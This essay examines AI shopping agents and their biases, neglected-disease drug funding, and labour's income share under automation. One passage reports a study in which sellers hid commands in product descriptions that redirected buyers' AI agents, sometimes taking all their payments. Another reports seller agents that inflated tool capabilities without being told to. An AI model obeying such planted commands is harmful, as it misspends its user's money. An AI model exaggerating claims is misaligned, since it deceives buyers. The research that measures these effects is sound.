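Ling and colleagues also found little sign of agents trading with each other. Money rarely flowed in both directions between wallets, and there was almost no core of wallets that both bought and sold. Most payments ran from a fleet of wallets to its hub. The operators of these fleets presumably wanted impressive transaction counts, which is a human purpose but benefits only the operators.

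So people still own the money, but whether their preferences guide how it is spent depends on how well agents understand them. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues identify two ways this can fail. The user may be unable to say exactly what she wants, or the agent may misread what she does say. Both problems grow with the number of things she cares about. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent mostly needs to know how she would trade one against the other. Someone buying a house cares about the commute, schools, light, noise and dozens of other things, some of which she may notice only during a viewing.

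Small errors about what a person wants can outweigh an agent's advantage in searching. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for matches for people. Each clone can search an infinite population but represents its owner slightly inaccurately. When enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates herself. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a benchmark of 31,865 real online shopping sessions in which language models given only a prompt were poor at predicting what shoppers did next.

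Agents can do well at simpler tasks. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long market that the AI developer ran for employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Its Claude models interviewed employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then posted listings and haggled with each other, with a budget of $100 for each buyer. The models made 186 deals, and the employees exchanged the actual goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Conditions were favourable because the participants were colleagues and had little at stake.

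### How a proxy's mistakes reach prices

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of damage from an AI agent's buying mistakes. Some damage affects only the person the agent buys for, who gets something worse than she would have chosen at the same prices. The mistakes can also affect everyone, because producers decide what to make based on what sells. If AI purchases differ systematically from what people want, prices stop reflecting those wants.

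Suppose that 50 people want a durable kettle and 50 want a pretty one, and that each group's agents buy the wrong kind 10% of the time. Ten people get the wrong kettle, but the shop still sells 50 of each, so sales still show manufacturers what people want. Now suppose that all the agents run on a model that favors products with pretty photos. They buy the wrong kettle for 10% of the people who want a durable one and never make the opposite mistake. Only five people get the wrong kettle, but the shop now sells 45 durable kettles and 55 pretty ones. Manufacturers will shift production toward pretty kettles, although nobody's taste has changed and people still own all the money.

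The second case shows how copies of one agent share the same mistakes. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that economists' usual assumption of diverse consumers may fail when agents do the shopping. Human shoppers make many mistakes too, but a developer can change how millions of agents shop overnight with a software update.

AI buyers' mistakes can sometimes leave consumers better off. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh showing that these mistakes can change how demand responds to price and so push prices down, sometimes by enough to outweigh what consumers lose from the mistakes themselves. Even then, producers get distorted information about what people want.

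### What AI buyers respond to

Several experiments have measured what AI buyers prefer when given no instructions about what to prefer. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favour writing by other models. They took 109 products from a shopping site, had a language model write a new description from each product's list of features, and asked models to choose between the human and AI versions. They ran each comparison in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. They did the same with abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films.

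When GPT-4 had written the AI version, models chose it for 89% of products, 78% of papers and 70% of films. Human raters, who didn't know which version was which, chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. The gap was widest for products, where people usually preferred the human description. With GPT-3.5 as the writer, the gap was smaller for products and vanished for films. Only 13 people took part, about six for each type of text, so the human figures are rough. The models are also several generations old.

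Both descriptions in each pair were of the same product, so a buyer would have lost nothing directly. But a seller who paid for an AI copywriter would have beaten one who didn't, even where human customers liked the result less. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax" on doing business with AI buyers. AI buyers' preferences also create demand for AI writing that people didn't ask for.

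Models may favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, studied employers who use language models to screen résumés that applicants have polished with language models. According to its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), models preferred résumés they had written themselves even when the content was equally good. Their measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. If most employers screened with the same model, applicants would have reason to use it too, so it could spread because it was already common.

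Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, studied shopping more broadly. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and asked three models to choose a good product for a typical person. They made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately. The table shows how these features would change how often a model chose a product that it otherwise chose 10% of the time.

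| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The models sensibly discounted advertising, preferred better ratings and responded to price about as strongly as human shoppers do. But they were also easily swayed by things unrelated to the product, such as its position on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it persisted when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. Telling them to prioritise price made them more price-sensitive, so users who state their preferences can recover some control.

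The models also made different choices from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top, and sales moved substantially between products, as they would if public taste had suddenly changed.

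The experiment by Allouah and colleagues shows that when a user says little about what she wants, the choice of model determines much of what the agent buys. It doesn't show that agents shop worse than people do, because human shoppers also favour products that have badges or appear near the top of a page, and the experiment didn't run the same test on people.

### Markets with agents on both sides

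*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market for restaurant meals and home repairs in which both customers and businesses had AI agents. The customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents, compared offers and paid. A customer gained from a purchase only if it met all her requirements. For example, if she wanted a meal that usually cost $20 at a restaurant with parking, the simulation valued that meal at $40, so she gained $20 by paying the usual price. She lost $20 if her agent bought the same meal at a restaurant without parking.

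The best agents came close to the ideal result when the system gave them the three most suitable businesses. They did less well when they had to search for themselves, though most still beat a buyer who took the cheapest matching menu without checking for things like parking. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the extra businesses.

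Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage by Bansal and colleagues' estimate, so a restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster sales agent than from better food.

They also tested dishonest sellers, who invented awards and reviews or wrote descriptions with hidden commands telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. These tactics often worked on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, and hidden commands sometimes redirected all their payments to the dishonest sellers. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, newer models made fewer obvious mistakes, such as overlooking the cheapest of several identical products. Current models are much stronger than these, so the exact figures are probably out of date.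 But both strong and weak models preferred first offers, so greater ability may not remove every bias.

Neither experiment let buyers learn from experience. The customers in Microsoft's market never returned to a restaurant, left a review or warned a friend, so a bad seller lost nothing after the first sale.

### What sellers learn to optimise

Sellers can already exploit AI buyers' tastes just by rewording a product's description. Allouah and colleagues gave a seller's agent one product's details and its competitors' current sales, then asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. One rewrite made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the tests. In the rest, it sometimes added as much as 23.6 percentage points to the product's share of sales. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the buyer's model.

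When all the sellers do this, their descriptions can lose their value to buyers. In *Toolflation* (2026), agents rewrote the descriptions of real software tools that other agents might buy. The vendors' original descriptions had served buyers well. The agents were told only to compete, but every model tested as a seller came to claim more than the tools could do. With one seller model, the claims became so detached from the evidence that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

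El and Zou found something similar when they trained models to win over simulated customers, but here the sellers' agents started exaggerating without extra training. This result also bears more directly on the selection of AI, because an agent that buys software tools is choosing which software gets paid for and developed further, and many of those tools will be AI agents.

A bad enough proxy could reverse the direction of selection without any fall in *q*. In the first section's example, the human-serving agent received 1.2 from human spending and its expansion-oriented rival received 0.8. Suppose that people's proxies rely on the rival's inflated claims and pay the two agents 0.95 and 1.05 instead. The expansion-oriented agent then spreads faster even at *q* = 1, when every dollar still belongs to a person.

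### What better proxies would change

Shahidi and colleagues argue the opposite, that good agents could give people more influence over what markets produce. Many firms profit from customers' limited attention, for example by selling phone contracts that don't suit how people use their phones. An agent could check a customer's usage against hundreds of contracts and switch whenever a better one appeared. It would also have no reason to respond to a countdown timer or a flattering advertisement. Producers would then earn more by making what people want than by persuading them to buy something else.

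Good proxies might also catch the late or hard-to-trace harms that people miss when they choose AI directly. An agent could keep records for years, pool them with other customers' records, and notice that students who used a certain tutoring program did worse in later exams. It could also test a tool before paying for it. *Toolflation* similarly recommends that marketplaces check sellers' claims against what the tools do. Even more simply, an agent could wait a few minutes for more offers, which would weaken the advantage of answering first.

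Whose preferences an agent follows depends on who provides it and who pays for it. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent that users bring themselves with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and has better access to the platform's data, but it may steer customers toward whatever earns the platform most. An independent agent is more likely to be loyal to its user, though a platform could slow it down or refuse to deal with it. If advertising pays for free agents, as it does for free search engines, even an agent that works across many platforms could serve advertisers as well as its user.

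People would still have to choose the proxy, and they could make the same mistakes as in choosing any other AI system. A user can easily tell whether her shopping agent is quick and pleasant, but she will rarely learn that it passed over a better product. Independent testing could help. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards showing each model's biases toward position, badges and price, so that users could at least compare agents before letting one buy things for them.

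## What do neglected diseases show about people with little purchasing power?

The customers discussed so far all had money to spend. For decades, economists have studied what happens when people urgently need medicine but can pay almost nothing for it. Neglected diseases are infections such as malaria, sleeping sickness and leishmaniasis (a parasitic disease spread by sandflies) that mainly affect people in poor countries. These diseases make a huge number of people ill, but companies have developed few products for them.

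### Why research follows revenue

A drug company pays for research and trials years before it can sell the drug, so it has to guess whether sales will cover the cost. Those sales depend on how many people fall ill and how much each patient, or her insurer or government, can pay.

The economists Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), put this into a simple model. Patients spend a fixed share of their income on the drug they need, and the company with the best drug earns profits until a rival invents a better one. New drugs for a disease then appear at the rate

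*n* = max(*kY* − *r*, 0)

where *Y* is the patients' total income and *r* is the interest rate. The term *k* combines the productivity of research, the profit margin and the share of income that patients spend on the drug.

Suppose that *r* is 0.05 and *k* is 0.005 for each billion dollars of income. A million patients who earn $40,000 each have $40 billion between them, so *n* is 0.15, or one new drug about every seven years. Forty million patients who earn $500 each have $20 billion between them and get a new drug every twenty years. If they earned only $250 each, companies would do no research for them, because even a permanent monopoly would earn no more than lending out the research money. In this formula, the number of patients matters only through their combined income, and how sick they are has no effect.

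Real differences in ability to pay have been about this large. An older comparison in *Developing countries and neglected diseases* puts public spending on drugs at under $6 per person in sub-Saharan Africa and around $240 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

### Counting the missing drugs

In the best-known count, from 2002, Trouiller and colleagues looked at new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Only 16 of the 1,393 that companies brought to market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, according to *Development of and Access to Products for Neglected Diseases*.

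In 2013 Pedrique and colleagues published a count for 2000 to 2011 that seems to show an improvement, with 37 of 850 products for neglected diseases. But they counted every new product, including vaccines and new uses or formulations of old drugs. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* breaks the 37 down into 25 new uses or formulations, eight vaccines and four new chemical entities. Most of the apparent improvement disappears if we compare only new chemical entities:

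| Period | What the count covers | For neglected diseases | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1999 | New chemical entities | 16 | 1,393 | 1.1% |
| 2000–2011 | New chemical entities | 4 | 336 | 1.2% |
| 2000–2011 | All new products | 37 | 850 | 4.4% |
| 2000–2011 | All new products, neglected tropical diseases only | 5 | 850 | 0.6% |

The last row comes from *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases*, which uses a narrower list of diseases. All five products were existing drugs with a new use or formulation.

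During the years Pedrique and colleagues studied, neglected diseases caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years (years of healthy life lost to illness or early death). So relative to their burden, these diseases got about a tenth as many new chemical entities as all others. Burden is only a rough guide to the need for new drugs, since a disease can kill many people who can't get an existing drug that works.

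Spending has grown a lot since Trouiller's time, but not because companies found a market. The main source on funding for neglected disease research is an annual survey called G-FINDER. Its results for 2023, in Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), show total funding of $4.17 billion, nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Governments provided 63% and philanthropy $929 million, or 22%, which leaves about 15% for companies. The Gates Foundation alone gave 83% of the philanthropic money, according to Impact Global Health, or nearly a fifth of the total.

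The money is also unevenly spread. HIV/AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis received about two-thirds of it, while research on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* reports that funding for global health research more broadly fell from $14.3 billion in 2021, when COVID-19 was driving it, to just over $8 billion in 2024.

A neglected disease can attract companies once it threatens richer people. Impact Global Health links a rapid rise in private research on dengue drugs to climate change, which has brought the disease closer to rich countries. *Current Pipelines for Neglected Diseases* (di Procolo and Jommi, 2014) examined 650 clinical studies and found that the risk of a disease spreading seemed to matter most in choosing what to study. Di Procolo and Jommi were less sure that the number of people already ill made much difference.

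### Does a bigger market cause more research?

These counts can't prove that a lack of money causes the lack of drugs. G-FINDER selects diseases partly because companies consider the market for treatments too small, so using its list as evidence would be circular. Some of the diseases might also be scientifically harder to treat.

In *New Drugs for Neglected Diseases* (2004), Bernard Pécoul, who ran a non-profit drug developer, argued that scientists already knew an enormous amount about the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, so a lack of scientific knowledge did not explain the lack of drugs for these diseases. Most of that research stopped at publication because nobody expected to make money by turning it into drugs.

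A good drug can enlarge its own market, so to measure how potential spending affects drug development, economists need markets that grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the drugs. Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used household surveys from 1996 to 1998 to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held these spending patterns fixed and let only the incomes and sizes of the age groups change, which gave them a "potential market" for each category in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000. Then they compared these potential markets with the drugs that US regulators approved.

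As baby boomers moved from youth into middle age, companies introduced more drugs for the middle-aged and fewer for the young. A 1% increase in potential market size led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs and 4–6% more drugs with new active ingredients.

When a drug category's potential market grew by 1%, its actual sales seemed to grow by about 4%, partly because each person also used more of those drugs. Research also grew four times as fast as the potential market, so the results fit a rule in which the number of new drugs is roughly proportional to actual sales. Acemoglu and Linn note that the extra drugs might be less useful than the average one.

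Dubois, De Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*. They measured a market by what patients, insurers and governments were willing to spend on a disease while a drug was under patent. A market 1% larger brought only about 0.25% more new chemical entities. At that rate, doubling the market brings about 19% more new drugs, compared with 100% more if the response were proportional.

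The difference matters most for the very poor. If one group of patients can spend a fortieth as much as another, they get a fortieth as many drugs under a proportional rule, but about 40% as many under Dubois and colleagues' estimate. Neglected diseases fell between the two, with about a tenth as many drugs as their burden would suggest. I wouldn't put much weight on exactly where that figure falls, since neither study covered markets nearly this poor, and donors paid for some of the drugs.

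Changes in policy have had similar effects. Acemoglu and Linn describe work by the economist Amy Finkelstein on three US decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for older people's flu shots. Companies responded by starting significantly more clinical trials of new vaccines against the same diseases.

Basic research seems to respond less to market size than drug development does. Medicare Part D, which began covering older Americans' prescriptions in 2006, suddenly enlarged the market for the drugs they use. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found that it had no causal effect on biomedical research over the following decade. This fits Pécoul's complaint. Scientists may study a parasite even if its victims are poor, but someone still has to pay for clinical trials and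 manufacturing.

### Eflornithine

In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness with melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that killed about one patient in 20. They used it because untreated patients almost always died. Anderson (2026) recounts in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* that the company behind a safer alternative had ended production in 1995 because the drug made no money.

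The safer drug, eflornithine, blocks an enzyme that cells need to multiply. Researchers first hoped to use it against cancer, and later found that it worked against the sleeping-sickness parasite and slowed hair growth. In 2000, US regulators approved a cream containing it, Vaniqa, for women with unwanted facial hair. Companies now had a reason to make the ingredient again, but not to sell the injectable form to patients in Congo or Sudan.

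The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the World Health Organization campaigned for the injections to return. It had become embarrassing to supply the ingredient for a cosmetic while people died without it. In 2001 the drug company Aventis agreed to donate eflornithine and other sleeping-sickness drugs as part of a five-year, $25 million programme.

The women who bought the cream helped patients they had never thought about, because the same molecule happened to be useful to both groups. But the drug reached African clinics through campaigners and a company that cared about its reputation among people who could buy its other products, not through the women's spending.

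### Paying for drugs that patients can't afford

Donations secured an old drug but couldn't produce a better one. Médecins Sans Frontières and several public research institutes founded the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003 to develop better drugs. It is one of about a dozen product development partnerships, in which governments and charities pay for much of the research and companies contribute compounds, expertise and manufacturing. DNDi and the company Sanofi developed acoziborole, which cures sleeping sickness with a single dose of tablets. The Democratic Republic of the Congo registered it in June 2026.

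These partnerships survive by satisfying donors, who can stop funding them. Funding for their neglected-disease research fell for five consecutive years to a record low in 2023, and the Gates Foundation cut its grants to them by nearly a quarter in 2024. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23% in 2025. At a meeting in Berlin in 2026, the German research official Veronika von Messling called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal", Anderson reports, but warned that funders could no longer promise to keep funding every good one. Sleeping sickness was no less deadly than before, but donor governments had other priorities, and people with the disease don't vote in Germany.

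The United States has also tried to reward companies without spending much public money. Under a 2007 law, a company that wins approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease receives a priority review voucher. It can sell the voucher or use it to have regulators review a different drug in about six months instead of ten. Four extra months of sales can be worth a great deal for a popular drug, and in 2015 a company paid $350 million for a similar voucher from a programme for rare childhood diseases. As with eflornithine, a product for the rich makes medicine for the poor profitable, but here the law creates that link on purpose.

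Vouchers are poorly targeted, though, because they reward regulatory approval rather than patients' recovery. A company can receive one without helping any new patients. Novartis received one in 2009 for a malaria drug that it had already sold abroad for years. Congress later tightened the rules on old drugs, but a company still doesn't have to make its drug cheap or available in the countries that need it.

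### How a purchase commitment works

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to help buy a product that doesn't yet exist or that companies don't yet make enough of. Donors call this "pull" funding because they pay for results, whereas a research grant is "push" funding.

The promise has to come before the company invests because of what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose only poor countries need a vaccine, and they want 100 million doses. The factory costs $300 million and each dose then costs $2 to make, so the company needs $5 a dose to break even. But once it has built the factory, it is better off accepting $2.50 than selling nothing, and the buyers know this. If the company expects them to bargain that hard, it won't build the factory, even if the vaccine is worth more than $5 a dose to the countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments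 for New Vaccines*, show formally that a binding promise before the investment can solve this problem.

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the first such commitment in 2007. It was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe how it worked:

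1. A company signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year for at most $3.50 each.
2. It received a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries were expected to need each year.
3. Donors paid out that share as a top-up on the company's first doses.
4. The receiving countries paid part of the price themselves.

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. The second rule, which tied the money to capacity, gave even a company without rivals a reason to build a large factory. With a simple subsidy per dose, such a company could build a small one and still collect the whole fund, just more slowly.

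Requiring countries to pay a small share of a vaccine's price can help donors avoid funding one that meets every technical requirement but that nobody wants to use. If a country refuses to pay, donors learn of the problem before they spend a lot. Kremer and colleagues think this test matters most for products that are a long way from being developed, because donors can't describe those precisely in advance.

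### What the pneumococcal vaccine achieved

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine and were receiving enough to immunise more than 50 million children a year. The price for these countries had fallen to $2.90 by 2020, when the US government was paying $137. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives by then. They also cite a 2011 study by Tasslimi and colleagues, whose estimates suggest that at the original prices the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for $83.

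Those figures are for the vaccine, and nobody knows how many of the children would have received it without the commitment. To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international agency, Gavi, bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

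The two vaccines could have differed for other reasons. The three economists had also helped to design the commitment, and an outside review in *Unjournal Evals* called for more robustness checks on their estimates. Still, the vaccine was so cheap for the good it did that the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding things up.

The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines is weaker evidence about invention. Companies already sold a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries and were testing versions suited to poor countries in late-stage trials, so the money mainly bought factories and lower prices. A commitment for a vaccine that scientists don't yet know how to make would be a harder test. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, see strong promise in these commitments but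 argue that they need to be combined with other measures.

### If the richer buyers are not human

Drug companies that ignored sleeping sickness didn't suffer for it. If the human share of demand, *q*, became very small, AI developers could similarly ignore people and prosper, however much people needed their help. So far the comparison seems sound to me.

The comparison is weaker on what would happen next, because the rich buyers in the history of medicine were people. Taxpayers, philanthropists and campaigners paid for acoziborole and the pneumococcal vaccine because they cared about strangers who were ill. An AI system spending for its own ends might care about people too, but we can't tell from the history of drug development whether it would.

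Lucky overlaps like eflornithine would probably also be rarer with AI buyers. Rich and poor people have the same kind of body, so a drug for one group often works for the other. AI buyers might pay for cheaper electricity and faster chips, which people can also use, but they don't get pneumonia and wouldn't need protection from it. They could also compete with people for land and energy, whereas women who bought eflornithine as a face cream took nothing from patients in Congo.

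People with a shrinking share of the economy may have one advantage over patients with neglected diseases, which is that AI could make research and production much cheaper. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, making research ten times as productive has the same effect as making patients ten times as rich. The forty million patients who earned $250 each were barely too poor to attract any research, but with that improvement they would get a new drug about every two years on the same income. If AI lowers costs that much, people might get what they need with far less purchasing power than they have now, particularly if they have a small share of a very large economy.

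People also have an advantage over sleeping-sickness patients, who had to wait for others to commit money on their behalf. People still control nearly all spending, and before their share falls they could use it to make binding commitments to AI developers, as donors did with vaccine makers.

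## If AI does the work, do people lose their spending power?

Most people get their spending power from a job, and AI that could do every job could end their wages. People also receive income from capital, such as profits, interest and rent, and from transfers, such as state pensions. If wages ended, the amount of human demand left would depend mainly on who owns the capital.

### Adding up people's income

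An economy's income goes either to people who work or to whoever owns the capital, counting land as capital. If *s* is the labor share and *h* is the fraction of capital income that goes to people, then people's share of all income is

*s* + *h*(1 − *s*)

Today *h* is essentially 1, because people own nearly all companies, buildings and land, directly or through funds and governments. The formula then gives 1 even if the labor share is zero. If AI systems came to own half of the capital, people would receive 80% of all income with a labor share of 0.6, but only 50% with a labor share of zero. Wages are a kind of insurance, because people who earn them would still have an income if they lost their capital.

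Transfers mostly move money from one person to another, so they change who spends it but not how much people can spend in total. They raise that total only if a government taxes income that doesn't belong to people.

In the long run, *q* will probably follow people's share of income, because people can spend more than they receive only by borrowing or selling what they own. The two aren't quite the same, since *q* includes only the spending that AI agents compete for.

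### Workers and owners today

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers received 53.0% of what businesses outside farming produced, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes that the share stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The stability that Kulveit and colleagues described seems to have ended, at least in the United States.

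AI probably explains little of this so far. The decline began long before chatbots, and Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that AI had displaced relatively few workers, Reuters reports. Pay can also rise while the labor share falls, if output grows faster than pay. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour grew 2.1%, while hourly pay grew 1.0% after inflation.

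The rest of the income goes to owners, and ownership is much more concentrated than work. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the poorer half of US households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds in early 2026. Federal Reserve data show that the next 40% held 11.6%, down from 17.2% in 1989, which leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) gives almost the same figure and specifies that it excludes retirement accounts, so the figure probably overstates the concentration somewhat. But even when every kind of wealth is counted, including houses, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) puts the poorer half's share at only 2.3%.

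If wages disappeared and people lived on capital distributed like this, total human demand would be as large as ever, but the poorer half of American households would together direct only one or two cents of every dollar spent. Much like patients with neglected diseases, they would have too little spending power to draw much effort to their needs.

### Why standard models send the labor share toward zero

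Philip Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), points out that in every standard economic model of automation, the labor share falls toward zero if automation goes far enough. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how this happens. They divide work into very small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking over time.

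Production needs every task, and doing more of one can't make up for a lack of another. As long as some tasks still need people and machines are plentiful, the supply of workers limits production, so wages stay high. If there are always harder tasks that machines can't yet do, wages can rise forever. But if there is a hardest task, then once machines can do it, a worker can earn only what a machine earns for the same work.

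From then on, output is proportional to *K* + *L*, where *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, and each machine can do one worker's job. The labor share is *L*/(*K* + *L*). It is 50% with one machine per worker and 1% with 99, even if the wage stops falling. Trammell compares workers to Italians, who together earn far less than the rest of the world because there are far fewer of them.

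Economists disagree more about wages than about labour's share of income. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse as full automation approaches, although output grows ten times as fast as it would without such AI. Trammell thinks wages could rise, because there would still be gains from people and machines each specialising in what they do relatively well.

### Paying for the human touch

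The models assume that buyers don't care whether a person or a machine did the work. Korinek and Suh consider what happens if society reserves some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people even after machines can do them. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

Customers might create such jobs without any rule. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, where the person who provides something is part of its value. He includes care, teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. Starbucks, for example, automated much of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store.

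Imas's argument relies on how economies have changed before. Farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. As food got cheaper, people spent most of the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that more than 75% of such shifts between sectors happen because people want different things as they get richer, and the rest because prices change. If AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people will in effect be richer, and rich households already spend a larger share of their money on dining out, entertainment and education.

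Imas and Graelin Mandel also had people bid for art prints. The promise that a print was the only copy raised its value by 44% if a person had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. This suggests people don't see AI art as truly scarce, even when only one copy exists. But art is a favourable case. By Imas's count, the relational sector employs nearly 50 million Americans, many of them in jobs like nursing. Nobody knows how much of a nurse's pay is for being human, because no machine can yet do the rest of the job.

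### A mild preference can be enough

Trammell shows that people wouldn't need to care very much about human work for labor to keep a large share. Suppose that a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is now the amount of machine-made goods she consumes and *L* the amount of human-made goods. Machine-made goods alone can bring her close to 10. Human-made goods can never add more than 1.

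Prices should be proportional to marginal utility, the extra satisfaction from a little more of a good. Otherwise people could do better by buying less of one good and more of the other. Here the marginal utilities are 10*e*^(−*K*) and *e*^(−*L*), so labor's share of spending is

*Le*^(−*L*) / (*Le*^(−*L*) + 10*Ke*^(−*K*))

Machines can multiply but each person can do only so much work, so the table holds *L* at 1 while *K* grows.

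| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Price relative to human-made goods | Labor's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but their price falls by more than 99%. People have so many of these goods that they would give up almost any number of them for slightly more human work. Nearly all spending then goes to labor, although human-made goods still provide less than a tenth of the satisfaction.

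### Why the labor share could fall anyway

Trammell doesn't expect spending to shift to human work, because other things would stay scarce too. The money could go to land, minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products instead. US mining alone makes up 1.2% of GDP, while all wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%.

Contests could also absorb a lot of spending. A company in a lawsuit wants better lawyers than its opponent has, so if AI makes legal work cheap, both sides may buy far more of it and spend as much as before. The same applies to armies, advertisers and hackers. Extra spending may eventually stop making a difference in court, because the evidence limits what lawyers can achieve, but in a war the larger force might keep its advantage at any scale.

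Some wants may never run out. People might always pay for more years of life, or for research into goods that don't exist yet. If artificial minds can be happy, a philanthropist who wants as much happiness as possible could keep paying to create them after everyone's own needs were met.

People's time is also limited. Going to a concert means giving up other entertainment that evening, so if machines offer something much better, people may skip the concert even if the tickets are free. Choosing most human-made goods similarly means giving up an alternative, since people can eat only so many meals and fit only so much furniture into a house.

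I think Trammell's strongest argument is about new products. He imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 predicting that singers would eventually earn nearly all income, because people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts but songs would still take as long to sing. A thousand years later, singing is still a negligible part of the economy, largely because people invented things like cars and smartphones that no number of horses could replace.

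Trammell captures this by replacing the first part of the formula with *N*(1 − *e*^(−*K*/*N*)), where *N* grows as people or machines invent new goods. With *K* and *N* both at 10 and *L* at 1, labor gets 9% of spending. If machine output grows tenfold and nobody invents anything, labor's share rises to 99%. If *N* grows tenfold as well, it falls to 1%. So the forecast depends almost entirely on whether invention keeps pace with production, and AI would speed up both.

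Imas replies that the labor share may well fall, and that he is claiming only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. He points to how much today's billionaires spend on handmade clothes, art and food. Trammell answers in the comments that rich people today can buy only what exists today, so their habits are weak evidence of how people will spend after centuries of new inventions. Both cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods, but that the US labor share fell as the country got richer.

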